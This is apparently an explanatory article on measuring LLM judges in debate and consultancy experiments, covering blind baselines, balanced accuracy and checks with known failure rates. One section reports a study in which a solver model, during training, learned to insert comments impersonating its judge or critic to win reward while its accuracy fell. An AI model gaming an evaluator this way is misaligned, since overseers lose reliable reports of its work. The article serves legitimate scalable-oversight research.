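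### Showing the judge only the answer

An answer-only verdict is the closest free-form equivalent of a blind score. The judge sees the task and the proposed answer, but no speech for or against it. Elasky and colleagues call this "opening-only consultancy" and consider it the nearest match to a plain AI judge that supplies rewards in training.

But the judge in this condition can still check the program itself. In one programming problem, the program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total, or report that no such tree existed. The proposed program reported that no tree existed only for totals below *n*, although the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Qwen3.5-35B traced the sample inputs and one easy case, found no fault and accepted the program. After a critic pointed out the lower bound, the same judge tried three nodes and a total of 3, where the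 smallest possible total is 5, and rejected the program.

The program already contained everything the judge needed to find the mistake, and the critic told it where to look. But a two-option judge who hasn't seen the story couldn't find the sentence about the extra fuel, however careful it was.

The amount of supporting argument contained in an answer depends on the task. A grid contains no explanation, so an ARC-AGI-2 judge has to work out the rule itself and sometimes rejects a correct grid after deriving the wrong rule. A program shows each step it will take, and a written solution to a mathematics problem may consist almost entirely of argument. An answer-only score on one kind of task therefore can't serve as a baseline for another.

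Judges are also biased towards accepting or rejecting before they read any arguments. Qwen3.5-35B accepted about 86 percent of programs when 73.7 percent were correct, while Opus 4.5 accepted 55 percent of grids when 60.5 percent were correct. The Qwen judge's prompt included an instruction to lean towards "correct" when in doubt, which may have contributed to its bias.

### What debate added

In these experiments, a critic reads the proposed answer and decides for itself whether to agree. Debate beat open consultancy on macro-F1 by 14.0 points with the larger Qwen pairing, 14.0 with Gemini and 15.7 with Opus. The difference was not significant with gpt-oss (1.4 points) or the smaller Qwen pairing (−0.2). The experiment was large enough to detect gains of about 3 to 5 points on those two pairings, so a smaller benefit is still possible.

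Compared with consultancy, debate mainly helped judges reject wrong answers. Based on the published error rates, Qwen3.5-35B rejected about 39 percent of the wrong programs after consultancy and 67 percent after debate, and it accepted about 95 percent of the correct ones in both cases.

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic improves the judge's accuracy only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. When its verdict was correct, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking 67 to 82 percent of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31 percent with one. In one case the critic named the input on which a program failed, and the judge replied by describing a line of code that didn't exist. Claude Opus rated all this behaviour and no human checked its ratings, but rating errors alone probably don't explain such a large drop. The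 evidence comes from only five pairings, so the two conditions are better treated as a promising hypothesis than as a rule.

The answer-only score also proved easy to move. For Qwen3.5-122B's programs, Elasky and colleagues changed the judge and its prompt while keeping the answers and speeches the same:

| Judge and prompt | Answer only | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original prompt | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
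| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler prompt | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original prompt | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler prompt | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Macro-F1 after debate barely changed, but debate's lead over the answer-only verdict fell from 17 points in the first row to about 4 in the third. Its lead over consultancy fell from 14 points to 2 in the last row, where it was no longer significant. The larger judge is the same model as the debaters, so their arguments gave it less new information. But the simpler prompt alone halved the lead over consultancy for the original judge. With gpt-oss, the same simplification lowered every score, partly because the judge more often produced verdicts the software couldn't read.

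A blind score also depends on the judge and the prompt. In a two-option study, however, chance accuracy is always 50 percent, so a reader can compare the blind score with it and tell whether a debate looks good because the blind judge did badly.

### A baseline that changes during training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, also compares debate with a judge that sees only the answer, but it trains a model against that judge. The solver, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, writes solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the question and the full visible solution, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic, which writes a short critique before the judge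 votes and receives a reward of one minus the solver's.

The solution is an argument as well as an answer. The prompt included a warning that the judge might be less capable and would rely entirely on the solver's explanation. During training without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, these comments appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions, and by 60 percent of the way through, they appeared in almost all of them. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

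The baseline therefore gets worse as the solver learns to exploit it. A blind judge's score can't fall this way, because the judge never sees the debaters' arguments.

The abstract of the study reports that debate recovered 45 percent of a performance gap. This figure measures something different from the gap that Khan and colleagues calculated. It is about the accuracy of the trained solver, not of the judge, and it starts from a solver trained with the answer-only judge. The top of the gap is a solver trained with the answer key. The peak accuracies were 72.6 percent for the baseline, 74.7 percent for debate and 77.3 percent for the answer key, so the share recovered is

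(74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45 percent.

Both ends of that gap are somewhat uncertain. The answer-key figure comes from a single training run. If its true peak were 75.9 percent, the bottom of the reported range, debate would have recovered about two thirds of the gap. Comparing peaks also favors the baseline, because its accuracy declines afterwards and nobody could find the peak without an answer key. The researchers consider it more important that debate held its accuracy than that it added 2 points to the peak.

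Plain accuracy would have been a poor measure of the judge's progress in this training. The solver's accuracy started slightly below the roughly 66 percent that the judge scored when solving the problems itself, and it rose to 74.7 percent with debate. A judge that accepted every answer would therefore have become at least 8 points more accurate without learning anything. The researchers instead used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts follow the true labels. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth.

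### Can balanced accuracy restore the 50 percent?

Since a correlation can give every guesser the same score, it is reasonable to object that free-form judging does have a chance score after all, and that researchers only need the right measure. Balanced accuracy makes the case most directly. Let *h* be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

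balanced accuracy = ½ + (*h* − *f*)/2.

A judge who always accepts has *h* = *f* = 1 and scores 50 percent, however many of the answers are correct. A judge who always rejects or tosses a coin also scores 50 percent. Balanced accuracy has the same formula as accuracy in assigned consultancy, where the experimenters make half of the answers wrong on purpose. With balanced accuracy, correct and wrong answers are instead given equal weight afterwards.

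Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the measure for choosing a judge to compare models. They point out that accuracy and F1 are sensitive to the balance of classes, and that F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. (Macro-F1 avoids the second problem by averaging over both.) They show that balanced accuracy is equivalent to Youden's *J*, which is *h* − *f*. The reason *J* matters here is easy to derive. If a share *p* of a model's answers is correct, the judge accepts a share

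*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + *pJ*.

If one model is right 70 percent of the time and another 60 percent, a judge with a *J* of 0.5 will report a difference of 5 points instead of 10. This assumes that the judge has the same *h* and *f* for both models. A judge with a *J* of zero will report no difference, whatever its accuracy.

The error rates that Elasky and colleagues publish are enough to estimate balanced accuracy for their judges, assuming that the share of correct answers was the same under each protocol:

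| Judge | Answer only | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 64% | 67% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 75% | 89% |
| Opus 4.5 | 62% | 63% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 77% | 76% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Measured by balanced accuracy, debate still helps the same three pairings and not the other two. Consultancy raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by almost 7 points but its balanced accuracy by less than 1, so most of that gain came from accepting more answers.

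Balanced accuracy can also show when a judge only appears to beat a coin toss. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Haiku 4.5 questioned Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to 513 very hard multiple-choice questions. If an answer counts as accepted only when Sonnet never changed it, Haiku accepted 24 of the 96 correct answers and 134 of the 417 wrong ones. Its verdicts were right about 60 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy was 46 percent. On an easier set of science questions, the same pair reached 76 percent.

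The objection is therefore right about guessing. Researchers who report accept-or-reject verdicts should probably give balanced accuracy, or *h* and *f* separately, alongside any other score. But this restores only the chance score, not the blind score that a two-option study also offers.

### What balanced accuracy leaves out

Balanced accuracy doesn't separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the argument. Qwen3.5-35B's 64 percent on the answer alone could come from tracing the program, knowing the problem, or having a sense of what good code looks like. If the answer also contains persuasion that makes the judge accept more wrong answers, the baseline falls, and a debate that only counteracts that persuasion will seem to have informed the judge.

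In mathematics, a bad argument can even lead to the correct answer. Elasky and colleagues ran pilot debates in which the judge had to decide whether the final number was correct. One solution reached the right number through a crucial unproved step, and the critic let it pass. They report that models kept reaching correct answers through nonsensical steps even on recently released olympiad problems. A judge who rejects such a solution for its reasoning is marked wrong. To be marked right, the judge has to ignore the bad reasoning and work out the answer independently, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* acknowledges, and that is much harder than spotting one faulty step.

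Researchers also need true labels to calculate *h* and *f*. In a two-option study, one answer key covers every judge and debater, but each new free-form answer needs its own label. Hidden tests can supply the labels for code, though not always reliably. When Elasky and colleagues had language models review BigCodeBench, another programming dataset, the models flagged problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. In one task, the instructions implied a list of ten dates, but the test required nine. In earlier experiments on that dataset, judges had accepted 90 percent of the programs labeled wrong after debate, compared with 30 percent when they saw only the answer. The researchers attribute most of that increase to problems with the instructions and tests. They began with code and puzzles because there may be no test to run on a research proposal.

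Much free-form work is only partly right. Suppose an expert gives five reports 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 marks out of 10, and a judge accepts the best three. If a report needs 6 marks to count as correct, the judge's balanced accuracy is 100 percent. At a cut-off of 8, the judge has accepted one of three wrong reports and scores 83 percent. At a cut-off of 4, the judge has rejected one of four correct reports and scores 88 percent. Guessing scores 50 percent at each of these cut-offs, but how far the same decisions score above that depends on which cut-off the experimenters choose.

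### Checks with a known failure rate

For some free-form answers, the task limits how often a false claim can be accepted, and nobody has to label answers to find that limit. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of a conference schedule meant to have no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 100 listed requirements and the judge checks one at random, a faulty schedule fails at least 1 time in 100, whatever the AI system says in its defence. For a claimed product of two matrices, a known randomised test catches an error at least half the time, so a wrong product passes five tests at most about 3 percent of the time if the judge runs them correctly.

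This limit resembles a guessing rate because it follows from the design of the check. But it can be too weak to be useful. A judge who carries out each check correctly 90 percent of the time would need more than 300 random checks to reduce the chance of accepting a faulty schedule to 5 percent. The limit also doesn't measure how often the judge would have been right without the checks. And it applies only to claims that are definitely true or false, which according to the paper rules out creative work, contested judgements and questions about what people prefer.
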